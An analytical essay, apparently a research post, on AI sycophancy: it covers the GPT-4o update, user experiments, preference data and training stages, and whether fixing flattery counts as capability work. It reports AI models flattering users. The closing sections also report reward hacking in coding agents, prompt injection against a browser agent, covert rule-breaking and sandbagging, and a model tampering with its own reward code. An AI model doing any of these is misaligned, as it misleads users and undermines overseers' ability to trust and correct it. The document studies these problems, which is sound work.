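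These are allegations and reported cases, not findings that sycophancy caused the deaths. The lawyers say their lawsuits pushed OpenAI to act, but they have an interest in saying so, and OpenAI's announcement does not mention the litigation. If the lawsuits did contribute, legal pressure helped to reduce sycophancy through the financial threat of damages, while market pressure from subscribers who wanted to keep GPT-4o worked against the change.

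### What OpenAI reports now

OpenAI's recent safety reports do not continue the series of sycophancy scores that began with GPT-5. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the report on the default ChatGPT models released on 6 August, has no section on sycophancy. Neither does the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, although it covers deception, obedience to restrictions and mental health at length. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy before each release, as it promised in May 2025, but these reports do not show whether newer models improve on gpt-5-main's score of 0.052.

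The closest published measure is emotional reliance, which OpenAI began reporting in October 2025. In the August 2026 tests, a simulated user tries to get the model to break OpenAI's policy over a long conversation, and the score is the share of the model's messages that follow the policy. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.961, and the model it replaced scored 0.989. OpenAI treats the two scores as comparable, though it acknowledges a statistically significant decline on self-harm, from 0.967 to 0.901. When it tried the model with real users, it saw no increase in bad responses on either subject.

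A good score for emotional reliance would not rule out sycophancy. A model could encourage a lonely person to call a friend and then call their hopeless business plan brilliant. Pulipaka and colleagues' tests of GPT-6 Astra provide some of the missing evidence, but their method is too different from OpenAI's to allow a comparison with GPT-5.

Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reports that Anthropic's 2026 study of actual Claude use found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. People seeking advice on these subjects may be especially unlikely to complain about an answer that agrees with them, so a developer that relied on complaints could easily miss the problem.

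OpenAI is again trying to make its models more pleasant. When it released GPT-6.2 in November 2026, Altman wrote that the new models were very smart but needed more work to be "nice to work with", and that upcoming releases would prioritise this. Mowshowitz (2026) reports mostly negative reactions to the model in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, and his main complaint is that it often fails to work out what the user wants. Fixing that would make it more useful without flattery. But if OpenAI judges the result mainly by whether people like the model and come back to it, it will rely on the same evidence that favoured HH.

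## Whether users and human raters reward sycophancy

A developer that judges a model by whether people like it and come back will reduce sycophancy only if people dislike sycophancy. Experimental results on whether they do seem to conflict, partly because researchers have compared different kinds of chatbot.

### Supportive and critical chatbots

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023), an influential early study of what causes sycophancy, found it in five AI assistants. According to *Don't Blame The Preferences*, the study also found that human raters often preferred well-written sycophantic answers, as did preference models, which developers train to imitate human raters. If raters reward agreement, preference training could teach models to agree with users.

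*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that studied users directly, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In one, 800 people each recalled a real dispute, such as leaving a sibling out of a party, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of two versions of GPT-4o, one instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified and the other to treat it as wrong.

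People who got the supportive version rated its answers 9% higher, trusted its competence 8% more and were 13% more willing to use it again (0.61 points on a seven-point scale). They were also 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in someone else's dispute, read a single reply and wrote to the other person. Half of those who read a supportive reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who read a critical one.

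Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy because it encourages people to use their products. They think market forces alone are unlikely to limit the harm and suggest that regulators could require tests before release.

The experiments support a narrower conclusion. The live experiment shows that people prefer a chatbot that always supports them to one that always condemns them, and no company has reason to sell the second kind. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the chatbots' full instructions in a preprint with the same title. The critical version had to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user described. The researchers had deliberately chosen disputes in which reasonable people could side with either party, so some participants may have rated the critical chatbot lower because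 it was unfair. They did not include a neutral version because they had found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

Tone may explain part of the preference. In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like. People were 0.83 points more willing to return after a supportive reply than after a critical one when the replies sounded machine-like, and the preprint's estimates imply a difference of about 0.26 points when they sounded warm. The difference between these two gaps was not significant after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes, so the evidence is weak. If the effect is real, a developer could make a model disagree with users and lose little business, as long as the model did so kindly.

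### How much more often models side with the user

Cheng and colleagues also compared 11 models with people and reported that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", but this gap is in percentage points. On about 3,000 requests for general advice, people endorsed the user's action in 39% of the answers that took a clear stance. The models' rates ranged from 77% to 94% and averaged 87%, a gap of 48 points. The paper's wording therefore understates the relative difference, which is 123%. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* also gives the gaps for individual models in percentage points, from 38 to 55.

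Another test by Cheng and colleagues shows that the headline figure of 49 can't be a relative increase. It used 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, which set the human rate at zero. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. A third test used statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed the act in 47% of the answers that took a clear stance. The headline figure is probably the average of 48, 51 and 47, although the 47 has no human comparison.

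The size of the gap depends heavily on which answers count. For the main results on general advice, the researchers dropped answers that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly opposed the user's action, because human annotators often disagreed about how to classify them. That removed 68% of the human answers and between 57% and 86% of each model's. The preprint's counts show what happens if those answers stay in:

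| Answers counted | People who endorsed the user | Models, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Only those with a clear stance | 39% | 87% |
| All | 12% | 25% |

The models still endorsed users about twice as often, but the gap shrank to about 13 points. Two of the 11, Qwen and the smaller Mistral model, clearly endorsed users about as rarely as people did. The human answers came from popular Reddit comments and professional advice columnists, and may be blunter than a friend's would be. Either count describes what developers supply, which users may or may not want.

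### A chatbot more sycophantic than those on the market

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared a chatbot resembling current products with a more sycophantic one, which is closer to the choice that a developer faces. In March 2026 they gave 1,510 adults in the United States ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after about three minutes with one of the two chatbots. The baseline chatbot's instructions imitated the style of ChatGPT. The other had the same instructions, plus one to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

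Both chatbots favoured the user's side. Of the arguments that the baseline chatbot raised, 62% supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic one. After each conversation, participants rated it and said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later task. The researchers acted on that choice for a random 1% of participants, which gave everyone some reason to answer honestly. They also varied the underlying model:

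| Change to the chatbot | Usefulness (1–5) | Enjoyment (1–5) | Share wanting it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| More sycophantic instructions | −0.07 | −0.03 | −1.5 points |
| GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o | +0.18 | +0.12 | +5.3 points |

Sycophancy had a small effect. Participants wanted the same chatbot again about 65% of the time, and sycophancy lowered that by 1.5 points (95% confidence interval roughly −3.1 to +0.1). The experiment is therefore good evidence that people do not want more sycophancy in decisions like these, but weak evidence that they would punish a company for it. The newer model's advantage was more than three times as large as this drop, so a company that wanted to please these users would do better to improve its model in other ways.

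Participants also seem to have barely noticed that the extra sycophancy made the chatbot less helpful. The baseline chatbot brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, although 82% of the 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted that it would push them apart. It also improved accuracy on tasks with a right answer. The more sycophantic chatbot mentioned fewer facts, gave the right answer less often and had almost no effect on people's choices, yet participants rated it only 0.07 points less useful.

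*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) found a sharper contrast between how people performed and how confident they felt. The study asked 557 people to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, which was that all three numbers are even. A chatbot then showed them more examples. Someone who guesses that the numbers rise by two and then sees 8-10-12 becomes surer of a wrong answer. With the default GPT-5.1 chatbot, 5.9% of participants found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random sequences of even numbers. The default chatbot raised people's confidence about as much as one instructed to be sycophantic.

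Everyone in that experiment used a chatbot, so it does not show that people would have done better alone. But the results help explain why customer pressure may not correct a sycophantic product, since people who have become more confident have no obvious reason to complain or switch.

The two larger studies also covered different situations. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants often had money at stake, while Cheng and colleagues' participants were discussing whether they had behaved badly. Someone choosing an investment probably cares more about getting the right answer than someone who has just fallen out with a sister. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people were more likely to want an AI's help with complex tasks and tasks that had a right answer, and less likely with moral ones. They accept that sycophancy could do more harm where people's identities are involved. Market pressure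 may therefore be more effective against factual sycophancy than against sycophancy in personal advice.

### Why sycophancy might settle above zero

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already supply about as much validation as users like. Economists call the amount of something that a person likes best a bliss point. A simple equation shows what this implies:

*U* = *M* − *k*(*s* − *s\**)²

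Here *U* is users' satisfaction, and *s* is the share of a chatbot's arguments that support the user. Satisfaction peaks at *M* when *s* equals *s\**, the share users like best, and the constant *k* sets how quickly it falls as *s* moves away from *s\**. A company gains by moving its model closer to *s\**, whether that makes the model more or less flattering. Competition therefore pushes models towards *s\**, but nothing pushes *s\** down to 50%, where the arguments would be balanced, so sycophancy settles at a level above zero.

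Evidence from current products fits this prediction. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, though none was as one-sided as their more sycophantic chatbot. The share of arguments supporting the user's leaning has fallen by 0.24 points a year since 2024, which is indistinguishable from no change. Models became far more capable in that time, so on this test greater capability does not seem to have removed sycophancy or made it much worse. However, the researchers switched to a different AI judge for models added after April 2026, which could hide a small trend.

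The GPT-4o episode only partly fits the idea of a bliss point. OpenAI's HH version may have been above that point, and after complaints the company returned to a version that was still sycophantic. But users had returned to HH more often in the A/B tests, which suggests that many liked the extra flattery, at least for a few weeks. The Decoder also reports a claim about the opposite case, too little flattery. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft manager, said that developers deliberately trained sycophantic behaviour after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personality.

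Companies may have reached the same stable level of sycophancy because they train on similar data, rather than because users like that level best. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested only two levels, 62% and 77%, and users slightly preferred 62%. If the equation has the right shape, *s\** is below the midpoint of about 70%. Users might like a balanced chatbot even more.

In Cheng and colleagues' study, the supportive chatbot endorsed users about as often as GPT-4o and GPT-5 did in the same conversations, so participants preferred something like an ordinary chatbot to outright condemnation. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants slightly preferred an ordinary chatbot to one that flattered them more. Neither study tested a chatbot slightly less sycophantic than current products, although that is the change a developer would most likely consider.

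The equation gives a rough estimate of the loss from that change. If the bliss point is exactly 62% and moving up to 77% loses the 1.5 points seen in the experiment, moving down to a balanced 50% would lose only about 1 point. The true loss could be larger if people dislike criticism more than they dislike excess praise. Still, market pressure may do little to stop a developer that wants to reduce sycophancy, even if it gives the developer no reason to do so.

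### What raters reward in training data

Developers also learn what people like from preference datasets, in which raters choose between answers to the same prompt. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, most of them at Meta, examined three of these datasets. They used their AI grader to score how agreeable each answer was, then compared how often raters preferred the more agreeable answer with how often they preferred the less agreeable one:

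| Dataset | Who chose | More agreeable answer preferred | Tied | Less agreeable answer preferred | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers acting as users | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Raters in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

With ties excluded, raters chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this preference is harmless because users are often right. For correct factual claims, the gap was above 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore doubt the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

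But one of the largest gaps they report is in Chatbot Arena, where users who made moral or interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid preferred the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to such claims, by 2.3 points. In Chatbot Arena, the gap also rose from 7.8 points in low-stakes conversations to 16.3 in high-stakes ones, while in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

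The difference probably depends on who is judging and why. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on answers to their own questions, so someone who asks whether they treated a friend badly also judges the answers. Community Alignment's raters were helping to build a dataset about differences in values. Chatbot Arena, since renamed LM Arena, is also more commercially important, because it is the leaderboard that Altman wanted OpenAI to top.

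Even a weak preference can have a strong effect once a developer trains on it. Suppose that raters choose the more agreeable of two answers 59% of the time. A standard way of turning such choices into rewards gives that answer an advantage of

Δ*r* = ln(0.59 / 0.41) ≈ 0.36

In theory, preference training multiplies the odds that the model gives the agreeable answer by e^(Δ*r*/*β*), where Δ*r* is how much more reward that answer gets than the alternative and *β* sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If the two answers start out equally likely, Δ*r* is about 0.35 and *β* is 0.1, the trained model gives the agreeable answer about 97% of the time. Real training has a smaller effect, because agreeable answers differ from others in many ways and developers stop before reaching this limit.

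Bhattacharjee and colleagues saw a much milder version of this growth in their experiment with scoring instructions. The difference in inappropriate agreement grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps to 1.1 after 250 and about 3 after 1,000. The training used prompts from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, but an AI judge scored the answers. The researchers did not train a model on the human raters' choices, so the effect of the gaps in those choices is unknown.

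### Where sycophancy enters during training

If human preferences were the main cause, sycophancy should jump during preference training. For *Don't Blame The Preferences*, researchers at Yale and Duke checked this in three small models whose developers had released a copy after each main stage. They ran three tests on every copy, and higher scores mean more sycophancy:

| Test | Model | Pre-trained | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
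|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops correct answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Echoes the user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Protects the user's self-image | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
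| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training began. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, lowered it in four and left one unchanged. The average change was only 0.3 points. Three of the four increases were in OLMo 3, so the effect may depend on the data each developer used.

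The largest late increase came from a different kind of training. In the last stage, OLMo 3's developers rewarded it for answers that a program could check, a method used to improve reasoning. Its rate of echoing the user's opinion rose by 11.7 points. Training meant to raise capability seems to have made one kind of sycophancy worse in OLMo 3. The same kind of training added only 1.5 points in Tülu 3, so this is not a general rule.

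The researchers also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's activations associated with sycophancy, then measured how strongly different examples activated it. Examples from supervised fine-tuning and preference training scored about the same on average. But the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many examples during supervised fine-tuning as during preference training, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model all came from supervised fine-tuning. These datasets contained many words such as "glad" and "pleased", so the measure may partly reflect a cheerful tone.

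This does not rule out human preferences as a cause of sycophancy. Many of the fine-tuning examples came from larger commercial models that had already undergone preference training, so a small model could pick up habits that human raters had rewarded in another company's model. The three models also have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to larger ones.

If the pattern holds more widely, developers need to work on sycophancy well before preference training. They could rewrite the example answers that contain unearned praise. In the preference data, they could give less weight to cases where raters rewarded agreement with a mistaken claim, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend. A broader group of raters might also help.

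### Why a late change could still transform GPT-4o

These results are compatible with the GPT-4o update, in which OpenAI changed its reward signals late in training and the model became much more sycophantic. They show what three particular training recipes did on average, and other changes in rewards could have larger effects. If the update weakened a reward that had been limiting sycophancy, as OpenAI believed, a tendency the model had learned earlier could have shown more strongly.

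The feedback also differed. The open models learned from fixed collections of paired answers, many to questions the raters hadn't asked, while OpenAI's new signal came from users rating answers in their own conversations. That is closer to Chatbot Arena, where people strongly preferred answers that agreed with their mistaken moral claims.

The tests could also miss a change like the one in GPT-4o. SmolLM3 already echoed the user's opinion 92% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, so later training had little room to raise its score. The self-image test measures whether an answer validates the user, not how strongly, so a model that went from calling a business plan promising to calling it genius could get the same score.

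OpenAI's work on GPT-5 suggests that rewards late in training can also reduce sycophancy, so developers aren't limited to the stage where sycophancy first appears. But penalising flattery in the reward signals may require a developer to overrule its own users' ratings, whereas rewriting its example answers does not, because users never rate those answers.

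## Whether work driven by usefulness counts as capability work

A developer that removes unearned praise from its training examples may care about honesty, or may simply want an assistant that people trust and keep paying for. The objection to sycophancy as a counterexample rests on the commercial motive:

1. The sycophancy score does not rise with capability.
2. Developers work on sycophancy because it makes their products more useful.
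3. Work that makes a product more useful is capability work.
4. So work on sycophancy is capability work.

A more cautious version of the argument omits the last two steps. In this version, the market will supply any work that makes products more useful, so alignment researchers who do this work add nothing.

Step 1 is only a concession, since steps 2 and 3 lead to the conclusion without it. Showing that a metric is uncorrelated with capability therefore does not answer the objection. The sycophancy tests on which capable models do better do not strengthen the objection either.

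Step 2 is true of some sycophancy. People who wanted help with everyday decisions slightly preferred a less flattering chatbot, while people discussing their own quarrels preferred support to condemnation. A developer that reduces flattery in personal advice might lose some popularity.

Step 3 is the weakest. If a company moves its servers closer to its customers, answers arrive sooner and the assistant becomes more useful, but the model cannot do anything new. The same applies to a sycophancy fix that leaves scores on knowledge and reasoning tests unchanged. If "capability" were defined to include everything customers value, calling something capability work would no longer be a serious criticism. People worry about capability research because a more capable model could do more damage if it were misused or misaligned, and moving servers does not directly add to that danger.

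### Three claims that need different evidence

The objection runs together three claims about a method, and a researcher would test each of them differently:

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| It raises capability | One model scores higher on capability tests after the method than after the same amount of ordinary training |
| It raises usefulness | Users who do not know which version they have prefer the changed model, or use it more |
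| Developers would do it anyway | Developers adopt it at about the same time without outside research, funding or pressure |

The claim that developers would do the work anyway concerns who needs to pay for it. Suppose that a charity funds a dataset of polite disagreement, which a company would otherwise have built six months later. Training on the dataset changes a model in the same way whoever paid for it. The charity's contribution is the six months. If the dataset prevents *g* sycophantic answers a month and arrives *T* months early, the contribution is:

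contribution = *g* × *T*

At a million answers a month, six months comes to six million answers. The contribution is zero only if the company would have done equally good work at the same time, which is a much stronger assumption than that it would have done something eventually.

The timing of the work may also matter. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite a report for the US Department of Defense that estimated that developers make about 75% of safety-critical decisions early in a system's development. Adding safety features late costs more and is sometimes impossible. Doing work earlier than industry would have done it can therefore still affect what industry builds.

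### Two meanings of "by default"

Hendrycks and Mazeika ask safety researchers to improve safety more than it would have improved "by default". Their main comparison is with what greater capability would have brought. In terms of the earlier equation, where *b* is the effect of one unit of capability on the safety score, a method's differential progress is:

Δ*S* − *b*Δ*C*

When *b* is five, a method that raises safety by five points only by adding one unit of capability makes no differential progress. If a sycophancy fix doesn't change capability, its entire safety gain counts as differential progress, whatever the developer's motive.

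"By default" could also mean what companies would have done without the researcher. The same fix might then count as no improvement, because the company was about to make it anyway. Hendrycks and Mazeika take this into account when they discuss which problems to choose. They expect problems to be neglected when they involve values that economic preferences leave out, rare catastrophes, harm spread thinly over many people, or the far future. They treat neglect as a reason to prioritize a problem, but do not reclassify well-funded safety work as capability research.

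Ren and colleagues define differential safety progress as improvement in safety relative to a system's "other attributes". That wording could include usefulness, but they measure only capability and computing power. Their advice on priorities also relies on capability. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* adds that properties closely tied to capability "can be left to capabilities researchers".

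However, a low correlation with capability does not show that companies will neglect a property. Ren and colleagues tested resistance to three kinds of jailbreak attack and found correlations with capability between −28% and −43%. Scaling evidently did not solve the problem, but companies have an obvious interest in preventing their chatbots from embarrassing them. Sycophancy is similar. The correlation can help predict which problems scaling will leave unsolved, but predicting which ones companies will neglect requires evidence about their incentives.

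Ren and colleagues also warn against "safety by association", counting research as safety work because a safety team or well-known safety researcher produced it. Calling research capability work because a product team paid for it is the same mistake in reverse.

### What companies have reason to supply

In 2020, the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in detail that industry would take care of much of alignment. He defines alignment as getting an AI system to do what a person or institution wants, and distinguishes it from existential safety, which means preventing AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. Companies need their systems to satisfy customers, so he expected them to pay for aligning one system with one customer.

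Critch scored ten research areas out of ten for how much they help existential safety and how neglected they are. The scores are his own judgements:

| Area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect expected in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning people's preferences | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Avoiding side effects | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
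| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

He gave preference learning a low score because its most likely use was to model consumers just well enough to sell them products or get them to click on advertisements. The advertising industry had long depended on preference learning. Companies were unlikely to neglect robustness, because they cannot sell a system that fails whenever conditions change.

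The interpretability row makes it harder to use Critch's argument to support step 3. Interpretability researchers try to make a model's reasoning understandable to people. Critch expected companies to invest in this work because it would speed up product development, but he still gave it one of the highest scores for helpfulness. He would have become less enthusiastic if all the work had turned towards commercial or military aims. He therefore thought commercial value made an area less neglected, but not useless for safety.

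He also contrasted consumer demand with governance demand, which is social and political pressure for technology to have or avoid some effect on society. Governance demand matters most for externalities, or harm to people other than the developer and the customer. A developer loses a customer if its assistant deletes the user's files, but may keep the customer if the assistant helps the user deceive a stranger, because the harm falls on the stranger.

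Sycophancy can harm the user or other people. Bad investment advice mainly hurts the user. But if a supportive chatbot makes a user less willing to apologise, as in Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, the person they wronged bears part of the harm. Consumer demand is least likely to correct this kind of sycophancy, because that person isn't the chatbot's customer.

Critch went further and argued that alignment work can shorten the time available for preparing laws and treaties, because it lets companies release powerful systems sooner. How much sooner depends on how companies decide when to release. Suppose a company waits until a model reaches 90 on some scale of reliability. The model is at 80 and gains two points a month, so release is five months away. Research that adds four points brings release forward by two months, and the released model still scores 90. But a company may instead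 accept some delay or cost for a better product, so that users get part of the gain as higher reliability. GPT-5's much lower sycophancy scores suggest that OpenAI did not use all its progress on sycophancy to release earlier, though nobody outside the company knows what date it would otherwise have chosen.

David Krueger makes a similar argument in the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*. Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, but as alignment improves, the system becomes useful enough to sell before it becomes trustworthy. Krueger calls this stretch the "ditch of danger". He imagines a system that would earn its owner a billion dollars and has a one in a million chance of killing everyone. With about eight billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths, nearly all among people who would get no share of the billion.

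Others are more hopeful about ordinary development. agarriga, in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, argues that research on language models shows intent alignment "basically happening", meaning that models are mostly coming to want what their developers intend. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* takes a middle position. It defines an "alignment windfall" as a method that is profitable for a company in the short term and also benefits the public in the long term, the opposite of an alignment tax. Companies can only choose among the methods they know about, so outside researchers can influence them by finding and publicising windfalls. If so, a method that companies gladly pay for may still exist only because someone else discovered it.

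The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* is more skeptical. It accepts that companies will build products and try to make money, but argues that this complicates aligning AI and raises doubts about whether current approaches are suited to preventing catastrophe. This criticism concerns which problems companies choose, and it could be correct even if no product improvement changed capability.

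### The dispute over preference training

Usefulness can still raise capability indirectly, because a more useful product brings in revenue and investment that pay for larger models. The longest argument about this effect concerns preference training, which safety researchers helped develop and chat assistants then made famous.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work between 2017 and 2020 on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He saw RLHF as a basic step that researchers had to take before they could study harder problems, such as supervising a model whose work people cannot judge. He thought it had made little difference to companies' revenue so far, since imitating good examples worked nearly as well. He expected it to matter more in time, but thought other people would have developed it by then anyway.

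A critic in the comments found this hard to believe. ChatGPT was two months old when the post appeared, and the critic argued that preference training was roughly the only difference between it and GPT-3. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and credited preference training with most of its success. No other capability-focused laboratory had set up its own version of preference training in the meantime, apart from Anthropic, whose staff largely overlapped with the original researchers.

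Christiano replied that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. Another commenter thought most of the excitement came from a free and convenient chat interface. But someone who had tried text-davinci-002, an earlier OpenAI model, reported that ChatGPT was clearly better at conversation on the day it came out.

Comparing OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 is a poor way to settle the dispute. According to comments in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, OpenAI trained the first to imitate the outputs that human reviewers had rated highest, and the second by reinforcement learning against a model of human preferences. Christiano had seen only modest differences between them, but the models may have had different training data. Reviewers' ratings also shaped both models, so comparing them shows at most what reinforcement learning added to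 a simpler use of human feedback.

The critic later cited Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot, known to users as Sydney, as an example of what happens without the technique. That argument relied on a guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot.

Christiano and the critic came closer to agreeing once they compared totals. The critic estimated annual investment in AI, broadly defined, at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion was 2–5% of it. Christiano could accept that figure. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed highly capable AI by one to four weeks, while the critic's estimate was closer to 8–16 weeks. Both estimates are guesses about the whole release, and preference training was one part of it. The two disagreed mostly about how much money a more useful product would attract. Neither argued that preference training had given the model much new knowledge.

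One commenter pointed out a problem with the argument that "it would have been done anyway". If others would have developed preference training regardless, the commenter argued, Christiano's work was neutral, and otherwise it was harmful because it sped up capability research. Christiano answered that doing something sooner has effects of its own, and that anyone who finds a harm must still weigh it against the benefit.

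His answer can be put in a line of arithmetic. Let *B* be the monthly benefit of having the method and *H* the monthly harm from faster capability research. If the work brings the method forward by *T* months, its net effect is:

(*B* − *H*) × *T*

A small *T* reduces both the benefit and the harm. A critic who dismisses the benefit because the market would have produced the work anyway cannot then blame the researcher for the full acceleration. The sign of the result depends on whether *B* is larger than *H*, and we cannot infer that from the claim that the work would have happened anyway.

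Reducing sycophancy probably has little commercial effect. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, extra sycophancy had much less effect than a newer model on whether people wanted the same chatbot again. A fix that changes demand so little is unlikely to attract much new investment, although the experiment covered only one kind of use.

### InstructGPT

InstructGPT, an ancestor of ChatGPT, shows how a method can raise a capability-linked metric without adding scale. In Ren and colleagues' data, benchmarks of human preference rise with capability, MT-Bench strongly and Chatbot Arena with a correlation of 62.1%. Those correlations don't mean that a developer needs a larger model to please people more.

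In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described training versions of GPT-3 on example answers by human contractors, then on the contractors' preferences between answers. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, people preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred the trained model's answers about 85% of the time. That fell to about 71% when the researchers gave the original GPT-3 a prompt with worked examples, so part of the gain probably came from making existing abilities easier to use.

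The training made an initial version of the model worse on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues reduced these declines by mixing in more of the original pre-training. The final training of the largest model took less than 2% of the computing power that went into GPT-3.

Judged by capability spillover, InstructGPT was mainly a gain in usefulness, with some loss of capability, but it later helped turn language models into a mass-market product. Its developers also had an alignment purpose. They wanted models to follow users' intentions and found that making models larger was not enough to achieve this.

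Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that training a model on human preferences can make it more capable. This applies most when people compare answers that differ in skill. The two authors suggest modelling lasting human values, such as knowledge and friendship, instead of preferences about tasks. InstructGPT's raters judged many kinds of task together, so it is impossible to tell from their approval how much of the improvement was in skill, obedience or tone.

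### Failures that customers notice and failures they do not

If market pressure explains alignment work, we would expect developers to work hardest on the failures that drive customers away. Three cases from 2025 are a rough test of this.

Customers can easily notice reward hacking in coding agents. An agent asked to repair a program may write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers, so the program passes its tests but fails on real inputs. When Anthropic released its Claude 4 models in May 2025, it reported that they were 65% less likely to take such shortcuts than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on tasks selected for being prone to them. The company presented this, along with better memory and tool use, as an improvement for developers. Claude 4 was also more capable in general, so the figure does not isolate the effect of work on reward hacking.

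Customers also have good reason to care about prompt injection, but they may not notice the hidden instructions until their emails or money are gone. In August 2025, Anthropic tested 123 attacks on a version of Claude that operates a web browser. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new protections and 11.2% with them. Anthropic said it wanted to make the tool safer before offering it widely, and began with a trial for 1,000 subscribers. The protections included permissions and a separate system for detecting suspicious instructions. Both would make the browser tool easier to sell without making the underlying model better at mathematics or science.

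Covert misbehaviour is the hardest of the three for a customer to notice, because the model conceals it. In a joint experiment published in September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a laboratory that studies deceptive AI, trained two OpenAI reasoning models to consult written principles against deception before acting. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

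| Failure | Would a customer notice? | Measured change | Developer's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Usually, when the code fails | 65% less likely than in an earlier model | Better results for developers |
| Prompt injection | Sometimes, after the damage | Attack success from 23.6% to 11.2% | Safer wide release of a product |
| Covert misbehaviour | Rarely | From 13% to 0.4% in o3 | Preparation for more capable models |

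OpenAI said that its models had little opportunity at the time to do serious harm by scheming, and that it was preparing for systems with longer and more consequential tasks. That counts against the claim that companies only work on failures their customers complain about. But OpenAI may still have had commercial motives. A company may want to reassure regulators, recruit researchers or avoid a future scandal, and customers dislike agents that pretend to have finished a job.

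The three results come from different tests, so the sizes of the gains do not show where a developer tried hardest. How easily training fixes a failure is also separate from how much the fix is worth commercially. Anthropic's automated researchers made far more progress on deception than on sycophancy, although a company has clear reasons to care about both.

### Whether commercial fixes reach further

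Even if a company funds a fix for its own reasons, the market may provide less than users or other people need. Every model that Conlon and Schwardmann tested for sycophancy favoured the user's side, which is direct evidence that competition had not produced a balanced adviser. Researchers who pushed sycophancy below the usual level would therefore be adding something the market had not supplied. This undermines the cautious version of the objection, at least for decisions like those in the experiment.

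A fix could also transfer to failures that no customer pays to prevent. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, tested a version of this idea by training a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, starting with political flattery. In a final task, which the model had not trained on, it could edit the code that calculated its own reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 attempts, whereas a model without the earlier training never did. Training the model to stop cheating in the early tasks made this tampering less common but did not eliminate it. The researchers had built the setting to encourage transfer between tasks.

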